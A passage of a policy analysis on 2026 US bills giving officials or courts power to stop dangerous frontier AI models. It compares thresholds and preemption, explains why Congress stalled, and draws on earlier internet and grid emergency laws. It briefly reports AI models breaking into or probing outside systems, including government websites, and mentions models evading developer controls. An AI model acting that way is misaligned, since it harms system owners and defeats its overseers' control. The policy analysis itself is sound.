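A state could apparently still create its own emergency power. The exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, and an order to shut down a model is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A duty to build a shutdown mechanism, like the one in SB 1047, might survive for the same reason. A developer could object that a state order interfered with the federal system, especially if the Secretary had examined the same model and decided not to act. State licensing would be much less likely to survive, because the clause on audits also covers approvals that a developer must get before releasing a model.

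### The 10^26 threshold

The emergency power covers only "frontier models", which the bill defines by the amount of computing used in training. The threshold is 10^26 operations, as the sponsors' summary confirms, although their July 22 copy of the bill misprints it as "10✖26", which literally means 260. The total includes the first training run, fine-tuning and other later training. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the emergency section sets no minimum revenue, so it could cover a start-up that had trained a large enough model.

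On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure included the later stages of training, so it is comparable to the bill's. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order against any of these models under the bill as written, however dangerous it turned out to be.

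The bill may still cover Anthropic's strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan's statement was compatible with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations. He added that if Fable 5 had needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer training methods made computing go about three times as far, a developer could match it with roughly 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold. The numbers are guesses, but his example illustrates how a model that the bill clearly covers could soon have an equally capable successor that it does not.

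The Commerce Department could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the threshold but not lower it. The department would have to review the threshold at least every two years and choose a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk. It would also have to consider improvements in training efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The restriction protects small companies from a regulator who might gradually extend the law to them, but Congress would have to pass another bill to cover dangerous models that fell below the threshold as training became more efficient.

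The rule on later models partly addresses the problem by covering "any model" trained substantially on the outputs of a model under an order, even if the new model is below the threshold. But it applies only to models that come after the order, so a small model that a developer had already distilled from a large one would be exempt.

The exclusivity clause has the same gap because it also applies only to frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would give the government no new emergency power over most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but it also wouldn't stop the government from trying to use export controls on them.

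Other ways to define a frontier model also have weaknesses. Pretraining loss, the measure Kaplan was discussing, shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use it to set limits on their own progress. Kaplan called it an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. A list of dangerous abilities would better match the sponsors' concerns, but developers might not know whether a model qualified until they had tested it. A simpler fix would be to let the department lower the threshold as well as raise it.

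### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been showing its draft to lawmakers confidentially before Politico obtained it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

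Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act, but it would give the government a right to sue rather than an emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could not halt a model alone. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reported that the department would have to petition a federal court, and a judge in Washington would decide.

The newsletter Transformer published the most detailed comparison of the two texts, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Hashim reported that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public.

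| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Outside evaluators | Need a license from Commerce | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Report of imminent danger | Within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
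| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge |
| Model during the dispute | Offline or restricted | Still available |

The same threshold can lead to different results depending on who applies it. Suppose government testers think there is a one-in-ten chance that a model will help a small group start a deadly outbreak. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could decide that this was a material risk and stop the model the same day. A judge reviewing the final order weeks later would ask only whether that decision was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge, who would decide independently whether one in ten was enough. The judge could also agree that the danger was real but refuse to stop the model because shutting it down would do too much harm.

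The difference between the 72-hour rules could also matter. If an evaluator discovered a danger halfway through a long assessment, the FRONTIER Act would require it to refer the danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, while Anthropic's draft, as Bot Mutiny described it, would apparently let the evaluator finish the assessment first.

Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock objected, as he had to Illinois's law, that unlicensed evaluators would compete to go easy on developers. Developers would also choose their own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, so some pressure to be lenient would remain. But those evaluators would need to meet federal standards and could lose their licenses for approving unsafe models.

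### The reaction, and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving it available. This is a fair criticism, although the judge would already have considered some of that harm in deciding whether the risk was catastrophic.

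Calvin also objected to the draft's preemption clause. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override the three state laws on frontier safety and leave child safety laws alone. But it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now. If he is right, the draft could leave the public less protected than no new law would, at least in states whose courts or legislatures were willing to act.

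Hashim complained that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. With state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, thought a bill that overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. The FRONTIER Act's requirements for evaluators could change over time, but its training threshold could not fall.

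Hashim found some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. The draft's lower threshold, 10^25 operations, is another advantage for anyone who wants broad coverage, because it would probably cover many of the Claude models that the FRONTIER Act misses.

David Sacks attacked the draft for that reason. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted him as saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on November 30, after Dario Amodei had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the draft's threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened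 that argument, because it meant that some frontier models were less than ten times above the threshold. Sacks's concern about start-ups is still reasonable, since better training methods will not stop small companies from using more computing.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it could enforce them against everyone. The June episode makes that fear understandable. If Anthropic's draft had been law then, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while a judge examined the jailbreak, and the government might well have lost. But the government would face the same delay if it were right about a much more dangerous model, because the draft makes it wait for a judge before it can act. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first but makes the developer wait too long for a judge. A bill could avoid the worst of both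 problems by letting the Secretary act immediately and requiring a judge's approval within a week or two.

Anthropic initially defended the draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" that the company had been recommending to federal and state lawmakers since June. Hashim reported that after the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints, but he did not promise to drop the requirement for a court order.

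No revised federal text appears to have become public by early December. In late October, however, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). This was a substantial concession on preemption, because the leaked draft would have prevented state courts from blocking models over catastrophic risk. But the company still wanted a judge rather than an official to make the decision.

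## How the 2026 bills stalled in Congress

No committee voted on the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026, so members of Congress never had to choose whether an official or a judge should issue emergency orders. Both bills were still in committee in late November. Guthrie, the chairman whose support the FRONTIER Act most needed, had seemed open to a deal in July but gave up on the bill in September.

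### The missed markup

Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said on July 1 that Congress needed a workable AI framework before the end of the year (Whitford 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). He thought a recent bipartisan House proposal, probably Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, could be a good starting point.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four other members, giving it three sponsors from each party. It came three days too late for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's July 20 markup, for which Chairman Guthrie had scheduled 29 bills, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026). The bill was referred to committee the day it was introduced, and U.S. House of Representatives records list no further action through September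 9.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, tried in August to get a markup in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted to add language on containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment, because of the Hugging Face breach. But in September Guthrie said the bill would no longer advance, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), an article based largely on New York Times reporting.

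Faisal blamed the delay mainly on committees that share responsibility for AI and whose leaders compete for credit and control. That could explain some of the FRONTIER Act's trouble, since two committees had a claim to it. It's a poor explanation for the AI Kill Switch Act, which went only to the Homeland Security committee and didn't get a markup either.

Other AI bills did get through committee. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was almost certainly not one of them, although the article's summary mentions a measure on transparency, incident reports and outside audits that sounds like it. House records show no committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, and Faisal reported that all four frontier AI bills of this Congress had stalled in committee.

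The AI Kill Switch Act gained cosponsors in the fall, but most were Democrats, whose party was in the minority and could not schedule a markup. Moran was the only cosponsor until September 15. By October 23 the bill had 12, according to House records. All nine members who joined in October were Democrats, and only Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida were Republicans. Neither bill seems to have had a companion in the Senate, where a small group was negotiating its own text.

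### What the party leaders wanted

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed that month that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, and that OpenAI's had reached US government websites. The disclosures could have helped supporters of a new law, but Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on September 15, several of them told Roll Call.

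President Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax" on social media. The day before the lunch, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The Commerce Department had used some of that power against Anthropic three months earlier. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would take some of it away.

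House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said AI companies could regulate themselves and "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". He warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. Neither House bill contained a moratorium, but he did not offer to bring up a narrower measure. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, even though the Democrats' AI commission had rejected the June draft.

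In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was still working with Amy Klobuchar on a bill he considered the right approach, but he doubted that it would advance. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had described the Senate talks as the most likely route to a law that year, despite disagreements over how far the law should go. A draft from Senate negotiators that month included a power to block unsafe models, so this was probably the closest an emergency power came to having a majority leader's support.

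The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Ted Cruz, whose committee would have handled the bill, said the two parties had not agreed on a text and that any markup would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). "I'm frustrated by that," he said. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations in mid-September. She opposed light-touch rules and would not accept preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard.

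Lau and colleagues reported that some senators tried to bypass the committees in September by fast-tracking two AI safety bills, but Republicans blocked them. One bill was from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The other was apparently Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have left the shutdown decision to companies (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). If that bill was blocked too, fear of giving an official too much power cannot have been the only obstacle.

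Hawley and Blumenthal also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to firm it up. Passing a bill was difficult partly because supporters of regulation had so many proposals to choose from. Roll Call found that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, but none had a critical mass of support (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

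On September 29 the White House offered a voluntary accord as an alternative to legislation, and Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The accord committed the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, but none of those commitments would let a government official stop a model.

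The accord nevertheless made it easier for Republican leaders to argue that self-regulation was working. So did OpenAI, which had paused training of its most capable models four days earlier and then said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. But OpenAI paused training only after its models had reached government websites. The New York Times also reported that, to keep releases on schedule, OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing. An official with emergency powers might have acted sooner, but only if someone had told the government about the problem.

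### AI measures that got further

The same Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which requires online platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a request, sexual images published without the subject's consent. Cruz and Klobuchar, who could not agree on a frontier AI bill the next year, were its lead sponsors. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2. Supporters could point to Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and Meta and other large platforms supported it.

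The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on data centers and electricity costs, moved quickly through the House. It was on the agenda for Guthrie's July 20 markup, and the House passed it on September 16, the day before Saxena's count appeared. (Saxena apparently did not count it as an AI bill.) Guthrie said in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Blasts Senate Democrats for Failing to Protect Americans* that the bill would make companies building data centers pay for the power they used. According to the Associated Press, it would only require state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of new power.

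Most Senate Democrats voted on September 30 against taking up the data center bill, arguing that it did not go far enough. The vote was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

| | Most visible victims | Main requirement | House committee | State law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
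| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People in the images | Platforms remove images within 48 hours | Energy and Commerce | No general preemption | Law |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Households with rising power bills | State regulators consider a pricing standard | Energy and Commerce | States make the decision | Passed the House only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A few hacked companies | Developers build shutdown controls and obey orders | Homeland Security | No general preemption | No markup |
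| FRONTIER Act | A few hacked companies | Developers accept outside assessments and obey orders | Energy and Commerce; Science | Limits state safety rules | No markup |

The AI Kill Switch Act stalled even though it went to one committee and had no general preemption clause, the two features often used to explain why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed. A visible victim probably matters more. Anyone can understand what happened to Berry, whereas the Hugging Face breach mostly took up engineers' time, and the disaster that an emergency power is meant to prevent has not happened.

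Sympathetic victims do not guarantee a law. The DEFIANCE Act had them too, and the House had not passed it by August 2026. A narrow duty helps because it leaves companies with less to oppose. Removing a picture is a small burden for a platform, while a shutdown could take a developer's main product offline for months.

Both bills that advanced also had the backing of a chairman who controlled a committee's agenda. Cruz led the TAKE IT DOWN Act and chaired Senate Commerce, and Guthrie promoted the data center bill and scheduled its markup. Neither Lieu nor Obernolte chaired either of the committees their bills most needed. Four bills are too few to separate these causes neatly, but a chairman's support is the only advantage that both bills that advanced had and both stalled bills clearly lacked.

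### Why polls did not move the bills

Voters seem to want someone to be able to stop a dangerous model. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, 86 percent of voters favored an off switch. But this was easy to agree with, because voters did not have to accept a drawback, such as losing a service that millions of people use at work.

Poll results on California's SB 1047 depended heavily on wording. Surveys commissioned by the bill's supporters found large majorities in favor, while one commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found more opponents than supporters. A member of Congress could reasonably suspect that a good advertising campaign would lower the 86 percent figure.

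Even sincere support may not affect many votes. Smith observed in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign. If a voter wants an off switch but chooses a candidate because of prices or health care, neither party loses much by ignoring the off switch. Voters also cannot learn from polls whom to blame. When a bill dies without a markup, there is no record of who opposed it, so a representative from a competitive district can truthfully say that the House never voted on it.

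### The year-end session

After the November election, Lieu's hope of passing his bill in 2026 depended on the lame-duck session, when members who lost their races or are retiring can still vote.

Congress had time during the session to pass a major bipartisan law. In mid-November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for energy projects. On November 24, influential Democrats still opposed it, and the absence of defeated House Republicans who had already left Washington was another obstacle, according to Political Wire's *Outlook for the Bipartisan Reform Bill Darkens* (2026). But Trump signed it on December 3, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026).

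The permitting compromise suggests that gridlock alone did not stop the AI bills. Guthrie's committee handled both permitting and AI, and it helped get that complicated compromise through in the last weeks of the Congress. But Republicans on the committee had worked on permitting for two years and the president wanted it, whereas the FRONTIER Act was four months old and its sponsors were still rewriting it.

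By late November Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline. Faisal reported that it would require outside evaluations of developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue, ten times the cutoff in their June draft. An office in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary would oversee them, and developers that left serious risks unaddressed could face "corrective orders". The outline is not bill text, so it is unclear whether such an order could shut down a model before a court rules.

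The annual defense bill was the other bill that could have carried emergency powers over AI. Senators proposed adding other technology measures to it. For example, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed tighter limits on chip exports. Nobody appears to have publicly offered text on emergency orders.

Even if someone had, negotiators usually ask the leaders of the responsible committee to agree before adding a provision. For the FRONTIER Act, that would have meant asking Guthrie.

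### Who will control Congress in 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027, so their leaders will decide which bills get a markup or a floor vote. According to a Political Wire headline on November 23, they were on track to win 260 of the 435 House seats.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey is expected to replace Guthrie at Energy and Commerce. Faisal counted him among the incoming leaders who favor stronger AI oversight, including a requirement to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours. But his 2026 proposal for a nationwide moratorium on new data centers surprised other members in June (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*). He may want to deal with electricity and construction before emergency orders.

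Cantwell is in line to take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Cruz. She had called for strong federal standards and independent testing, and by early October she had published her own framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) replied that a federal law would help consumers and companies only if it overrode state laws, so the argument over preemption will continue under the new majority.

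Other Democrats have asked their leaders to move faster. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the candidates for majority leader on November 19, urging them to take up AI safety on the first day. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a select committee on AI that could subpoena executives and company records. The committee would give the Senate one place to investigate AI companies but would not settle which House committees get to write a bill. In the House, more than two dozen members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to look for common ground among the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and other proposals.

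Emergency orders are only one item on this agenda, along with testing, incident reports, data centers and Casar's proposed limits on self-improving AI. Any of these would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even 260 House Democrats would need 30 Republicans to join them. Unless Democrats hold 60 Senate seats, they will need Republican votes even to end debate.

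## Two earlier tests: emergency powers over the internet and the power grid

Years before the AI bills, Congress considered emergency powers over two other technologies that private companies run. In 2010 three senators proposed letting the president order emergency measures at the country's most important computer networks. Opponents called the bill an internet "kill switch", and it never became law. In 2015 Congress passed a highway bill with a section that let the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders to electric utilities.

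### What the 2010 cybersecurity bill allowed

Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut independent who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, introduced S. 3480, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, on June 10, 2010. His cosponsors were Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat. The three senators wanted to fill a gap in the law. The Department of Homeland Security had told the committee that in a cyberattack the government might rely on section 706 of the Communications Act, the 1934 wartime power over communications networks. According to the committee's report on the bill, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), section 706 might let a president shut down a whole network, but it did not clearly allow a smaller step, such as blocking one piece of malicious code. Nor did it clearly allow an order to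 a power plant. Ted Lieu's office made a similar argument in 2026 about the awkward use of export law against Anthropic.

Under the version the committee sent to the U.S. Senate (2010), the president could declare a national cyber emergency if a cyberattack on "covered critical infrastructure" was under way or imminent. The director of a new cybersecurity center would then order the owners to carry out their response plans and take any further emergency measures. Owners would have to comply immediately. They could propose a different measure, but would have to follow the original order until the director agreed that theirs was at least as effective.

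The bill covered only systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. The department took that to mean some combination of more than 2,500 prompt deaths, more than $25 billion in economic damage in the first year, evacuations lasting over a month, and severe harm to national security. The figures for deaths and damage are each 250 times those in the AI Kill Switch Act. The comparison is loose, because the 2010 figures determined which systems an order could cover, while the AI figures describe harm that has already happened.

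The bill required the "least disruptive means feasible" and prohibited the government from taking control of a company's systems. But it let the director restrict communications passing over a covered network if no other measure would protect it. Parts of a telecommunications network could be covered, so the critics were exaggerating a limited power that the bill did contain.

### The "kill switch" campaign

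Twenty-four groups from the left and right, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute and a gun rights committee, signed a letter dated June 23, 2010 (Center for Democracy & Technology, *Civil Liberties Issues in Cybersecurity Bill*). They objected that the bill did not specify what the government could order and that it let the president renew an emergency indefinitely. They wanted the bill to list the permitted measures and to require that any limit on speech be the least restrictive one available, but they did not ask senators to reject it.

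Businesses were divided over the bill. TechAmerica, a large technology lobby group, warned of "the potential for absolute power", as CNET reported. Microsoft and Symantec supported the bill, according to the committee's *Microsoft Corporation, Others Support Lieberman, Collins, Carper Cybersecurity Legislation*. Stark (2010) reported in *Cybersecurity Draft Would Narrow Contentious Provision on Internet Control* that the Internet Security Alliance, another industry group, preferred it to a competing bill from the Commerce Committee's leaders.

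The sponsors replied in the committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) that their bill would make a president "far less likely" to use section 706, which had fewer limits. That was a reasonable defense, but it meant telling a worried public that the president might already have a kill switch. The bill also left section 706 in force and had no exclusivity clause like the FRONTIER Act's, so a president could still have chosen the older, broader power.

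On June 24 the committee adopted a revised version that required Congress to approve any emergency longer than 120 days. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *S. 3480, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act* (2010) called this a welcome change. The center still wanted the bill to name the actions the government could compel and to let owners go to court if the department wrongly classified their systems as critical.

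The committee approved the bill by voice vote the same day, two weeks after its introduction. Harman, a California Democrat, had already introduced a House version with Peter King, a New York Republican (Harman 2010). S. 3480 got much further than either of the 2026 House bills on AI emergency orders. Lieberman, its lead sponsor, chaired the committee. A chairman's support helped two AI-related measures advance in 2025 and 2026, but S. 3480 never reached a Senate vote. Lieberman expected the Senate to merge it with other cybersecurity bills, including the one from the Commerce Committee. His committee did not file its report until December 15, less than three weeks before that Congress ended and the bill expired.

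### Egypt's shutdown and the 2011 bill

In late January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The outage lasted about five days, according to *Senators decry link between Egypt, 'kill switch' bill*, a news report on the Infowarrior mailing list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concluded from the shutdown that nobody, including the American president, should have the power to turn off the internet.

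Lieberman, Collins and Carper called Mubarak's action "totally wrong" and said they would never support a law that let anyone shut down the internet, according to *Egypt move revives US 'kill switch' debate* (2011). They distinguished a ruler silencing his critics from a government defending its networks against attack. That describes their purpose accurately, but people who distrust a government worry about what it could do with a power.

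On February 17 the three senators introduced a new version, the *Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act of 2011* (U.S. Senate, 2011). It stated that no federal officer or employee "shall have the authority to shut down the Internet", even under section 706. It also let owners challenge a decision that their systems were critical in federal court. Riddell (2011), in *Senators Dump Internet 'Kill Switch' for Cyber-Attack Response*, found it otherwise almost identical to the 2010 bill.

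The disclaimer would have limited the president's power very little. The bill did not define "shut down the Internet", and one of its findings called such a shutdown technically impossible. The president would have kept the power to order emergency measures at particular systems. Collins (2011), in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, described these measures as precise and targeted. Section 706 might also still have allowed measures short of a complete shutdown.

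The industry welcomed both changes, but the bill still failed. LegiScan's *US SB413* (2011) lists a committee hearing on May 23, 2011, as the bill's last action.

Mubarak's internet shutdown in Egypt did not cause the 2010 bill's failure, because the bill had expired more than three weeks earlier. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, told Bloomberg that the original bill's vague language would have caused trouble in the House anyway. The shutdown probably made an existing problem worse for the second bill.

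The emergency power may not have been the main obstacle. Lieberman and Collins left it out of their next cybersecurity bill, which also failed. In August 2012 a motion to end debate on that bill got 52 votes, eight short of the number it needed. The US Chamber of Commerce had led opposition to the bill's security standards for private companies. S. 3480 had also contained security requirements, which might have been enough to stop it without any argument about a kill switch.

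### The emergency power over the grid

In December 2015 the U.S. Congress passed the FAST Act, a five-year highway law. Section 61003 added section 215A to the Federal Power Act, the main federal law on electricity. Section 215A applies in a "grid security emergency". This can be a direct physical attack, or a cyberattack, solar storm or electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that disables electronics) that disrupts the equipment controlling the grid. The event must significantly affect the reliability of important parts of the grid, or there must be an imminent danger that it will.

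The president first has to identify the emergency in writing. The Secretary of Energy can then order, without notice or a hearing, any measure the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore reliability. An order can go to the owners, operators and users of important grid equipment, or to the organizations that write and enforce reliability standards. The Secretary must consult the industry and the Canadian and Mexican authorities if there is time.

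Suppose malicious software is spreading through the control systems of several utilities. Once the president has signed a determination, the Secretary could order the utilities to disconnect those systems and operate their equipment by hand. The order would lapse after 15 days. The Secretary could renew it for another 15, but only if the president found in writing that the emergency continued or the measure was still necessary. The law does not limit the number of renewals.

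A utility that spent heavily on extra crews to comply could ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, to let it recover the costs. If the costs were substantial and prudent, and the utility could not recover them through its ordinary prices, FERC would have to create a way to do so. Electricity customers would probably pay in the end. If the order protected the power supply of a critical defense site, the site's owner or operator would pay the extra cost.

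The law also protects a utility from penalties if obeying an order makes it break a reliability standard or an environmental rule, unless it acts with gross negligence. S. 3480 would have given companies more protection from private lawsuits, barring many suits over actions they took in good faith to follow an order. People who suffered a serious injury or lost a home could still have sued, but the federal government would have defended the company and paid the damages. The bill would have reimbursed only federal agencies and gave companies no way to recover the cost of complying.

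### Metcalf and the highway bill

On April 16, 2013, attackers cut communication cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and fired rifles at its transformers, disabling 17 and causing about $15 million in damage. Grid operators rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout, and nobody was hurt. The attack received little national attention until early 2014, when newspapers reported that a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission considered it terrorism.

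The idea of covering physical attacks in an emergency law for the grid was older than the Metcalf attack. In June 2010, the same month that Lieberman introduced S. 3480, the House passed the GRID Act by voice vote. That bill also provided for emergency orders after a presidential determination, and it covered direct physical attacks. The Senate never passed it. Metcalf showed that someone could damage the grid with ordinary weapons, which is a good reason to include physical attacks in an emergency law, and it may have made members more willing to return to the idea. But the attack's clearest result was that in March 2014 FERC, the existing regulator, used authority it already had to order new standards for the physical security of substations.

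The emergency power became law because Congress attached it to a highway bill that it badly wanted to pass. Congress had been extending highway programs for short periods, and members of both parties wanted a longer law. In November 2015 the House added the grid provisions by voice vote, the law firm Morgan Lewis reported. Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, sponsored the amendment, which Fred Upton of Michigan, the Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, had developed. On final passage, a member could oppose the emergency power only by also voting against money for roads. The House passed the final bill by 359 to 65 and the Senate by 83 to 16.

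### What separated the two cases

The table compares both measures with the two House bills on AI.

| | S. 3480 | Section 215A | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency | President | President | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | Ongoing or imminent cyberattack | Attack or solar storm, or imminent danger of one | Covered incident has occurred | Present or impending catastrophic risk |
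| Purpose of an order | Keep critical systems running | Keep electricity reliable | Restrict or stop a model | Restrict or stop a model |
| Length of an order | 30 days, renewable to 120 without Congress | 15 days, renewable without limit | No expiry date | Up to 45 days, then 90, renewable without limit |
| Result | Committee approved it | Law | No markup | No markup |

A narrow trigger is not a fully convincing explanation for why Section 215A became law and S. 3480 did not. Section 215A is narrower in that it applies to only one industry, but it requires no particular number of deaths or amount of damage, whereas S. 3480 covered only systems whose failure would be a catastrophe. The grid law also leaves the emergency measures unspecified, which was the civil liberties groups' main complaint about S. 3480, and it lets the president renew an emergency indefinitely.

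Those groups had much less reason to fight the grid law, because an order to a utility mostly raises questions of engineering and cost, while an order to an internet provider could silence someone.

Utilities were also used to federal orders. Since 1935, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act had let the government order a power plant to run in an emergency. FERC already enforced reliability standards and could arrange for companies to recover their costs. Section 215A added to the government's existing powers over utilities, while S. 3480 would have created a new agency with authority over companies in many industries, some of which had little experience of federal security rules.

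The two measures differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The GRID Act, which failed in 2010, is a closer comparison because it covered the same industry as the 2015 grid law, with the same regulator and a similar trigger. Those features were therefore not enough to get an emergency power passed. By 2015 the Metcalf attack had happened and supporters could attach their text to a highway bill, but control of the Senate had also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate a cause either. The safest conclusion is that Congress will sometimes grant such a power before a disaster, at least over an industry it already regulates closely.

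The AI bills have more in common with S. 3480. No federal agency had regulated frontier models the way FERC regulates electricity, and CAISI's testing was voluntary. Some critics treat restrictions on AI models as restrictions on speech, as the Cato Institute did with the 2024 licensing draft. By early December 2026, neither House bill had been attached to a must-pass bill. Lieu also put "kill switch" in his bill's title, although Lieberman and Collins had spent months denying that S. 3480 contained one.

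Compensation would be harder for AI than for electricity. A utility under an emergency order normally keeps selling power, and its extra expenses are fairly easy to measure. A developer under a shutdown order loses sales, perhaps for months, and has no regulated rates through which to recover the lost revenue. Congress could pay developers from public funds, but taxpayers might have to compensate a company whose carelessness had caused the emergency.

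The FRONTIER Act is closer to the grid law, section 215A, because its orders expire unless an official renews them in writing. But that official would be a cabinet secretary, while section 215A requires the president to take personal responsibility for each 15-day period.

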